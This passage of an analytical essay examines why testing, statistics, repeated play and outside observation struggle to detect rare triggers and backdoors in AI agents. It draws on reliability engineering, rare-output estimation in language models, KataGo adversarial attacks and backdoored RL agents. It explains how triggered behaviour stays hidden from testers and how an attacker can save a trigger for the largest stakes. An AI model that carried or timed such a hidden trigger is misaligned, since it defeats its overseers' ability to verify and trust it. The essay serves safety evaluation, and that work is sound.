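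Proxy goals are harder to handle. The AI might pursue its own notion of health, Y\*, which usually agrees with the measured outcome Y. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bounds return to −1. Bellot and colleagues instead assume that when Y indicates health, Y\* does too with probability at least 0.9. The medical bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82.

This assumption alone can never rule out a decision, because it allows for an AI that counts d0's bad outcomes as good ones. The bound for d1 is now 0.9 × P_d1(z, Y=1) − 1, which is below zero however common z is. If the observer also knew that Y\* indicates health in at most 10% of the cases where Y does not, prediction would become possible again. In the example where z occurred 90% of the time, the lower bound would then be about 0.42, compared with 0.575 for an AI that pursues Y itself.

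Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) object in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this treatment covers only proxies that stay correlated with the real objective when the environment changes. They consider goals that lead to the same optimal behavior in every training environment but to very different behavior in some other environment. They prove that if the training procedure could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

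Their example is an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that are always right. It might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to different reports only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Such code works like an unplanned trigger, and it is missing from the training data because the engineer could not have labeled it correctly. The result does not show that the wrong goal is likely, since real training procedures may favor one goal over the other.

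### Agents that do not maximize expected utility

The usual defense of expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that the preferences are not circular. As Levine explains, an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it started with, minus the payments. Competition may therefore favor agents without such preferences.

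This is a reason to expect rough consistency, but an observer also needs constraints on the agent's beliefs and goals, because any behavior can look rational under some combination of them. Bellot and colleagues use grounding to limit the beliefs and the observed utility to fix the goal.

If the agent does not maximize expected utility, Theorem 1 does not apply. The observer may correctly prove that the agent expects d to work better than d\*, and the agent may still choose d\*. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) therefore treats the step from beliefs and preferences to action as a separate component, the *decision mechanism*. Faults in different components can lead to similar behavior, so the behavior alone may not reveal which component is responsible.

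An agent that breaks the assumption can still be predictable. Bellot and colleagues mention systems that developers train never to take a harmful action, however high its expected utility. Someone who knew that such a rule had no exceptions could rule out harmful actions without any calculation, but a record of obedience is weak evidence that there are none.

Experiments can partly test how well the assumption describes current language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the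 right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This supports treating capable models as if they had beliefs, at least for yes-or-no questions of this kind. But the scores are averages over a fixed collection of cases, so a model that abandoned its usual beliefs in one case out of 500 would score almost as well.

### Assumptions that restore prediction

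Knowing what causes what can make up for limited data. Suppose the observer and the medical AI both know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Then setting someone's blood pressure has the same effect as finding it at that level. Among patients in the record with high blood pressure, d1 worked for all of them and d0 for half, so the AI must expect d1 to be better by 0.5. The assumption is false in the five-type example, where a patient's type affects both. Where it is true, z can be rare, but it must appear in the record, because the observer gets the success rates from cases with z. An untested trigger has no such cases. Bellot and colleagues also tighten the bounds with a milder assumption, that hidden factors don't distort the comparison among patients who share some other measured trait.

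Another option is to assume that the agent copes well with change. An ordinary thermostat does not. Levine points out that if someone wired it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would respond to a falling temperature by cooling the room further. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to track what causes what. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this. If an agent with a known utility does nearly as well as possible under every intervention on a single variable, an observer can almost always recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects that utility.

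The method is to vary the situation gradually and note when the agent's choice changes. In Levine's illustration, a hidden condition determines which of two treatments works, and an experimenter controls how often the condition is present. A competent agent switches treatments at the frequency where both have the same expected utility. Because the observer knows the utility, the switching point gives an equation for what the agent expects the treatments to do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a related result for agents that can reach many different multi-step goals. An observer can estimate from their choices how the environment responds to actions, and the estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer.

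Both results apply to agents that are competent across a wide range of situations, but when an agent may have a trigger, it is uncertain whether the agent remains competent when the trigger appears. Suppose the trader assumes that the agent's utility is the number of contracts honored and that it does well under every possible order number. The trader can then conclude that the agent will honor order k, but only because the trader has already assumed that order k is not an exception.

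## How many tests it takes to see a rare behavior

A trader who won't assume that order k is safe can keep placing orders until order k turns up. How long that takes depends on how often the behavior occurs among the inputs the trader tries, and for rare behaviors it is often longer than anyone can wait.

### The chance of seeing the behavior

Suppose a behavior occurs with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. By the same reasoning as for the trader's 10,000 orders, n tests all miss the behavior with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

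1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. For the trading agent, p is one in a million:

| Random test orders | Chance of placing order k at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 4,610,000 | 99% |

Random orders sometimes repeat a number. A trader who never tries the same number twice is certain to find k within a million orders.

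When a trigger works only part of the time, p is the trigger's frequency multiplied by the fraction of the time it works. The language model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave harmful answers to 8.7% of remarks about a boring fishing trip. A tester who already had such a remark would need to send it 33 times for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer. If such remarks made up one in 10,000 ordinary requests, a tester sampling those requests would need about 344,000 requests for the same chance.

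When the behavior never appears, the same formula gives an upper limit on its rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the *rule of three*, and it means that if the behavior never appears in n tests, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of never seeing the behavior in n tests. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

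For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.61. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) therefore gives 4.61 million successful tests as the requirement for a failure rate of one in a million.

After 10,000 honored contracts, the trader can correctly conclude that the rate of broken contracts is below 3 in 10,000, though this limit is 300 times the real rate. The limit applies to the average over all order numbers. An agent that broke 3 contracts in 10,000 at random would have the same average rate as one that always broke the contract at 300 particular numbers.

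### Longer triggers

Testers can sometimes try every input. Ashmore describes a test system that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine could try them all within a day at that speed. With a copy of the program, the trader could try all of the trading agent's order numbers on a single core in under an hour.

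Each extra digit in the order number would make that search ten times longer. Text is worse, because a language model reads it in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and there are many more tokens than digits. The small models that Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If a trigger must appear at a fixed place in the prompt and the tester fills that place with random tokens, the search grows like this:

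| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Random tests for a 95% chance | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,262 | 145,000 | 0.14 seconds |
| 2 | 2.3 billion | 7.0 billion | 2 hours |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 11 years |
| 4 | 5.4 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 515,000 years |

A trigger that works anywhere in the prompt is easier to hit. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens has about 1,000 places for it, so the tester needs about a thousandth as many prompts. But adding one token to the trigger multiplies the number of prompts needed by 48,262, which more than cancels the gain. Because real prompts are not random, a common phrase would turn up much sooner than the table suggests, and a string that nobody types might never turn up. Investigators who can see inside the network have better ways to find triggers than guessing.

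### Failures once in a billion hours

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. A common target for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

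By the rule of three, we would have to run a system for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to about 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) did the calculation for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a failure to 114 years.

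They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the failure rates reaches the required level after 23 fixes. But even if the trend continued that far, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

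Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can check that independence by testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an analyst who assumed independence would estimate a rate more than 300 times too low. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

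Systems that receive few inputs are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected wait falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years if a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second. Public language models receive far more inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a behavior with a probability of one in a billion occurs about once a day.

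Ordinary software often contains faults that very rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent errors first, so the remaining faults mostly cause errors rarely, and each further improvement takes longer.

### What the tester believed beforehand

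Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem with Bayes' rule. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first see a billion hours without failure. After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, the probability of a further billion is about one in a million.

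An observer who has good reasons to trust the system can begin with a more favorable opinion of it, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one example, the system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test lasts only a thousand hours. The observer then has to believe almost from the start that the system is that reliable.

Computers have since become much faster, so testers can simulate far more running time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge this in a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and deny having proposed any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They argue that as tests become easier to run, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

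Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied how a tester's confidence changes when the tester doubts that the tests are independent. Their example uses a target from a British nuclear plant, at most one failure per 10,000 demands. If the tester assumes independence, 99% confidence in this target takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. They then considered a tester who sees a 5% chance that failures tend to come together, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the tester's beliefs. As tests without a failure accumulated, this confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero.

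This happens because a system with clustered failures can pass a series of tests of any length. In the extreme case, it either fails every test in a series or passes them all. If it fails with probability slightly above one in 10,000, it passes the whole series with probability about 0.9999, whether the series has ten tests or ten million. A system with independent failures becomes less likely to pass as the series grows, even if its failure rate is acceptable, so a very long run without failures starts to be evidence for the worse system.

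This calculation assumes that the tester gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that the problem is smaller when the tester gives that possibility some weight. In their follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend paying more attention to the probability that software has no faults. For an agent that may have a trigger, much of the evidence for that probability has to come from how the agent was built or from an inspection of its code.

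In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) apply the same cautious approach to a question closer to the trader's. They calculate the lowest probability that software will run without failure in the future, across a collection of possible starting beliefs.

The independence of tests is especially doubtful when a trigger depends on a lasting condition. If an agent starts breaking contracts on a certain date, 10,000 orders placed in one afternoon test only one date.

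### Estimating a rate without seeing a failure

Some tests almost produce a behavior, and knowing this is useful. A language model usually picks its words at random, using probabilities it computes. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that the model's answer will show a given behavior. A query that the model refused might still have had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. Anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate the probability of a specific answer without waiting for it to appear.

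Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a batch of queries grows in a regular way with batch size. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase, to 10^−2 for 10,000 queries and 10^−1 for 100,000. To make forecasts, they give each query a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, explains why many distributions have upper ends of this form.

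Their main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, their method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

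Wu and Hilton studied a related problem, estimating how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true frequencies, and selected tokens with frequencies between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to expect one sighting of any given one of these tokens.

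One approach, *importance sampling*, is to draw suspicious inputs more often than they naturally occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the trader suspects round numbers and draws half of the 10,000 test orders from the 1,000 numbers that end in 000. If k is one of them, it will come up about five times. The trader made k about 500 times more common than usual, so each sighting counts as about 1/500 of a sighting, and the estimated rate comes out near the correct one in a million. If k is not a round number, the trader will almost certainly not see it and will estimate a rate of zero.

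Wu and Hilton used the network itself to decide which inputs to suspect, by calculating which changes to the input would raise the target token's score. They also tried methods that don't require finding any input that produces the target. In one, they recorded the activations just before the model's output, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. They then counted how many of these would produce the target. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but the recombination method also did better than ordinary sampling.

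Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that do not search for inputs. SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number, illustrates why. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen number, but we can easily estimate how often that number would occur by treating the outputs as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and the same range of frequencies. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. They start with a set of artificial activations, keep those closest to producing the target token, make altered copies of them, and repeat with a stricter cutoff. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each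 round.

They found that importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. The recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse.

These experiments used models with one, two or four layers, and the rare event was always a single token. An artificial activation may also not match any possible input. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee.

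### Smooth tails and isolated switches

An engineer can load a bridge beyond its expected traffic, measure how far it bends, and estimate the load at which it would break. This works because more load produces more bending. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software usually has no such measure of stress. It tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, and an input next to one of these may cause no failure.

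Jones and colleagues could extrapolate because their queries varied in how likely they were to get a harmful answer. Many that failed still had some chance of getting one, and this chance rose smoothly across the most promising queries.

The trading agent's risk has no such slope. Its probability of breaking the contract is one at order k and zero at every other order. If a sample doesn't include k, even its ten most dangerous orders have zero risk, and extrapolating from them can't predict the risk at k. Importance sampling has the same difficulty, because the agent is no closer to breaking the contract at order k − 1 than at any other order except k.

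Language models rarely assign an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the method of Jones and colleagues almost always has probabilities to extrapolate from, but these may have nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose two models differ only in that one has a backdoor, and they behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. If no query in the sample contains the trigger, every query has the same elicitation probability in both models, so the method must give both the same forecast. That forecast could be accurate for the clean model and badly wrong for the one with the backdoor.

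Methods that use activations can fail in the same way. Wu and Hilton's recombination method and Parulekar and Liu's method both start from activations near the model's output, recorded on sampled inputs. If a backdoor is in earlier layers and none of those inputs activates any part of it, the recorded activations and the resulting estimate are the same as for a clean model.

Many real triggers are less isolated than this. Some networks respond weakly to part of the trigger, and this response can guide an estimator or a search method. Unplanned triggers may often be easier to find this way, since nobody designed them to stay hidden, but an attacker has a reason to minimize partial responses.

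### Rates and the inputs people choose

These rates are averages over an input distribution, and they hold only for inputs drawn from that distribution. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and leave that case for later work.

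Suppose the trading agent used twelve-digit order numbers, and the trader placed three million random test orders without a broken contract. The rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. The true rate for random numbers would be one in a trillion, so the limit would be correct, but a million times higher than the true rate.

Now suppose an accomplice of the programmer assigns the numbers and gives k to one order in every thousand. The agent then breaks one contract in a thousand, which is a thousand times the trader's limit, even though the trader's arithmetic was correct.

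## What other agents can learn from repeated play

The accomplice who assigns order k is playing a game against the trader, who also makes choices, such as what to order and when to stop. Game theorists have studied what players learn about each other by playing repeatedly. Each player sees what the others do only in the situations that arise, and those depend partly on the players' own choices, so some false beliefs can last indefinitely.

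### Beliefs that play never contradicts

A *strategy* is a player's full plan, including what to do in situations that may never arise. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' actual strategies. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker condition, the *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what that player believes about the others, and these beliefs have to be right only about moves that occur. The definition places no other restriction on beliefs (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015).

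Suppose a buyer repeatedly places a small or a large order, and a seller honors or breaks the contract. Each round has these payoffs:

| Order | Seller honors | Seller breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Small | buyer 1, seller 1 | buyer −1, seller 0 |
| Large | buyer 3, seller 3 | buyer −10, seller 0 |

The seller plans to honor every order. The buyer knows the seller honors small orders, but wrongly believes the seller would not honor a large one. The buyer therefore always orders small, and both players get 1. Nothing contradicts the buyer's belief, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the buyer could get 3 from this seller by ordering large.

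An onlooker can't tell it apart from a Nash equilibrium in which the seller does plan to break large orders. That plan doesn't hurt the seller as long as nobody places a large order.

The buyer could find out by trying a large order, which gains 2 in every remaining round if the seller honors it and loses 11 once if the seller breaks it. Even a buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller is honest should try one if at least 50 rounds remain. The buyer could also reason from the seller's payoffs, since breaking a large order would give the seller 0 instead of 3. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about each other's payoffs. Neither method helps much with the trading agent, because the trader doesn't know which order to experiment with and the agent breaks the contract at order k regardless of its own payoff.

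The buyer's mistake lasts because distrust keeps the buyer from placing the large order that would correct it. A buyer who wrongly trusted the seller with large orders would place one and learn the truth. Misplaced trust can also last if someone else controls whether the situation that would expose it arises. A trader who kept trading forever would eventually see order k if order numbers were random, but if an accomplice assigns them, the trader will keep trusting the agent for as long as the accomplice avoids k.

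Misplaced trust can also last until the player has a reason to do something new. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) finds the same kind of false belief in the mistake that the economist Robert Lucas warned governments about. Lucas argued that a pattern in past economic data may disappear once a government bases a new policy on it, because people respond to the policy. A trader who places a first large order because the small ones went well takes a similar risk.

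### Reputation

Some game theorists have asked what one can infer about a player's motives from a record of cooperation. In the *prisoners' dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the number of rounds is fixed and known, rational players should defect in the last round. Since they will defect in the last round regardless, cooperating in the round before it gains them nothing later, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

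In experiments, people often cooperate anyway. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that this can be rational if players are unsure of each other's options, motives or behavior. If a player thinks their opponent might be someone who always repays cooperation with cooperation, a selfish opponent gains by acting like that person for most of the game and defecting near the end. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behavior well, as they reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

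On this view, a partner with a cooperative record either cooperates by nature or is selfish and still values future business more than the gain from cheating. A trader can guard against the selfish kind by being careful near the end of the relationship and by keeping each order too small to be worth stealing. The trading agent fits neither description, because it breaks the contract at order k even if this costs it a lot of future business, and it honors its last order unless that order is number k.

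A good record can make a rare trigger more probable, because it rules out agents that cheat often. Suppose the trader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is always honest, a 40% chance that it breaks one contract in a hundred at random, and a 10% chance that it cheats only on one randomly chosen order number. After the agent honors 10,000 randomly numbered orders, the probability that it is always honest rises to about 83.5%, and the probability that it has a trigger rises to about 16.5%.

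The reputation model may still describe the programmer. A selfish programmer with an accomplice would let the agent build a good reputation on small orders and save k for an order worth stealing.

### What trading is worth

Suppose the trader makes a profit of 1% of the price when the agent honors a contract and loses the whole price when it doesn't. The trader places 10,000 orders for $100 each, then one for $1 million, and keeps trading whatever happens. The expected profits are:

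| Who picks the order numbers | 10,000 small orders | One large order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | $9,998.99 | $9,998.99 | $19,997.98 |
| An opponent who saves k for the large order | $10,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$990,000 |

With random numbers, the exception costs the trader about $2 on average. An order is worth placing if its chance of being order k is below 1 in 101, and with random numbers that chance is almost ten thousand times lower than the threshold. With the opponent, the trader does slightly better on the small orders than with random numbers but loses heavily on the large one.

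If every order were for $100, waiting would be a poor strategy for the opponent, because after 100 honored contracts the trader would have earned enough to cover one theft. The danger comes from increasing order sizes, which a good record encourages. The trader can limit the possible loss by capping order sizes, without knowing anything about k.

In game theory, a strategy's *exploitability* is how poorly it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Game theorists can calculate this exactly for simple games, but for complicated ones they look for an opponent that does unusually well against the strategy and use its results as a lower bound on exploitability.

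### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than human professionals, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, measured in *visits* per move.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it had to follow the ordinary rules. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. When the researchers blocked this trick, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained another one.

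The new adversary led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Such rings are rare in KataGo's games against itself, so it had little chance to learn how to handle them. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions in which KataGo missed the right move even after a billion visits.

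The adversary that almost always beats KataGo loses to amateurs. Rating systems such as Elo give each player a single number and predict results from the difference, so a rating is a model fitted to behavior. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so any such rating must predict that KataGo will almost always beat the adversary. The ratings on KataGo's own site are based on more than two million games, all between KataGo networks. More games of that kind would make the ratings more precise without revealing the weakness.

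People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

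### Defenses in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from the one KataGo then used. They trained new adversaries against each program, and all of these won games with ring attacks:

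| Defended program | Visits per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another adversary exploited a new weakness in the December 2023 network by inducing it to give away two stones at the wrong moment. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

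The defenses made attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round network, beat that network in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The nine-round network could also beat all the adversaries it had trained against. Someone who tested it only on those would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, location and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training the network on one did not reliably help it against another.

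KataGo switched to stronger transformer networks for its training games in August and September 2026. No one appears to have published a test of these networks against ring attacks. Switching to transformers is not much reassurance on its own, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built had the same weakness. They suspect the weakness comes from a program learning only by playing against itself.

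Training an opponent against KataGo exposed in months a weakness that years of ordinary play had missed, but the method would work less well on the trading agent. The Go adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, but an opponent learning by trial and error against the trading agent would get the same result from every order until it happened to place order k. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations where an agent fails and doesn't require training an opponent. This search would also struggle to find order k if the results of nearby orders didn't help locate it.

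### Backdoors that an opponent's moves activate

An attacker can use moves in a game as a trigger, as they can use text in a language model's prompt. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes a backdoor in agents that learn to compete in two-player contests through *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards. The agent plays normally until its opponent makes a particular series of moves, then plays to lose quickly. In tests in four competitive environments, activating the backdoor lowered the agent's winning rate by 17% to 37%. The paper mentions automated trading as one use of competitive reinforcement learning.

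*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) points out that any opponent who knows about such a backdoor can gain an advantage by choosing when to activate it. The agent's overall winning rate can therefore be accurate for almost all opponents but far too high for the few who know. Suppose an agent normally wins 60% of its games but only 30% when an opponent activates the backdoor, and one opponent in a thousand knows how. Its overall winning rate is 59.97%, about twice its chance of beating the opponent who knows.

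Testing the agent against stronger opponents might not reveal a planted backdoor. The Go adversary found KataGo's weakness by learning to win, but the moves that activate a backdoor don't have to be good moves, so a skilled player may never have a reason to make them.

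## When knowing the mechanism improves prediction

If neither testing nor play is likely to reach a trigger, an observer can study how the agent works. Someone who has the trading agent's program can find the line about order k in a few minutes. Most agents are harder to read than this program. Philosophers and economists have also argued that people can often predict behavior very well without studying the mechanism that produces it.

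### Predicting from the outside

Dennett predicts that if you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will answer thirty-five, allowing for a few who mishear, refuse to cooperate or make a slip of the tongue. The prediction requires no knowledge of brains, and he thinks it would work just as well for any Martians we could talk to.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to measure what such predictions save. A picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form five black squares, a short phrase describes them. Even when some dots are the wrong color, the phrase and a list of exceptions can take fewer than 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. Beliefs and desires easily qualify, since a few sentences about them can replace a vast amount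 of physical detail.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Nothing is hidden, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the future perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimeter wide, it would fill a screen three kilometers across.

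Predicting this computer's next chess move from the rule would require updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knows the computer is playing chess can look for the best move instead. This is a strong argument for the intentional stance, because the observer has perfect white-box access and is still better off ignoring most of what it reveals. Dennett agrees that predictions from the physical stance beat those from the design stance, which beat those from the intentional stance. But he calls the amount of computation that the physical and design stances require "usually unbearable".

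He also defends simple models that make mistakes. Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for a certain rate of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each prediction. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. A trader who treats order k as noise is doing what Jones does, which is sensible unless someone is saving order k for the largest bet.

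### Looking inside before something fails

Dennett expects people to change stances as their purposes change. Someone might take the intentional stance towards a chess computer as its opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairer. But people in his examples often give up the intentional stance because its predictions have already failed. A chess player starts with a high opinion of a program and lowers it as flaws appear. People who find someone's behavior too unpredictable may stop reasoning from beliefs and desires and rely on the response patterns they have noticed. They can do this because they survived the earlier surprises, whereas an agent that breaks only its largest contract gives no warning before it does so.

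In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones have similar accounts of a woman named Ella, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett grants that a close enough examination might have settled the question in advance, though it would have required the design or physical stance. He argues that her death would not necessarily prove Brown's account better overall, because Jones's may predict better on other occasions. That is a reasonable way to compare two accounts of a person's whole life, but someone trying to prevent her death needs a correct prediction on this one occasion.

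An observer therefore needs some reason to examine the agent's mechanism before the failure. Dennett's explanation of why the intentional stance works provides one. He writes that if natural selection shaped the creatures on a distant planet, they will respond appropriately to "at least some of the more common event-types in this environment". This gives no assurance about rare events, so an observer has more reason to examine the mechanism when an agent is about to meet something unlike the events that shaped it.

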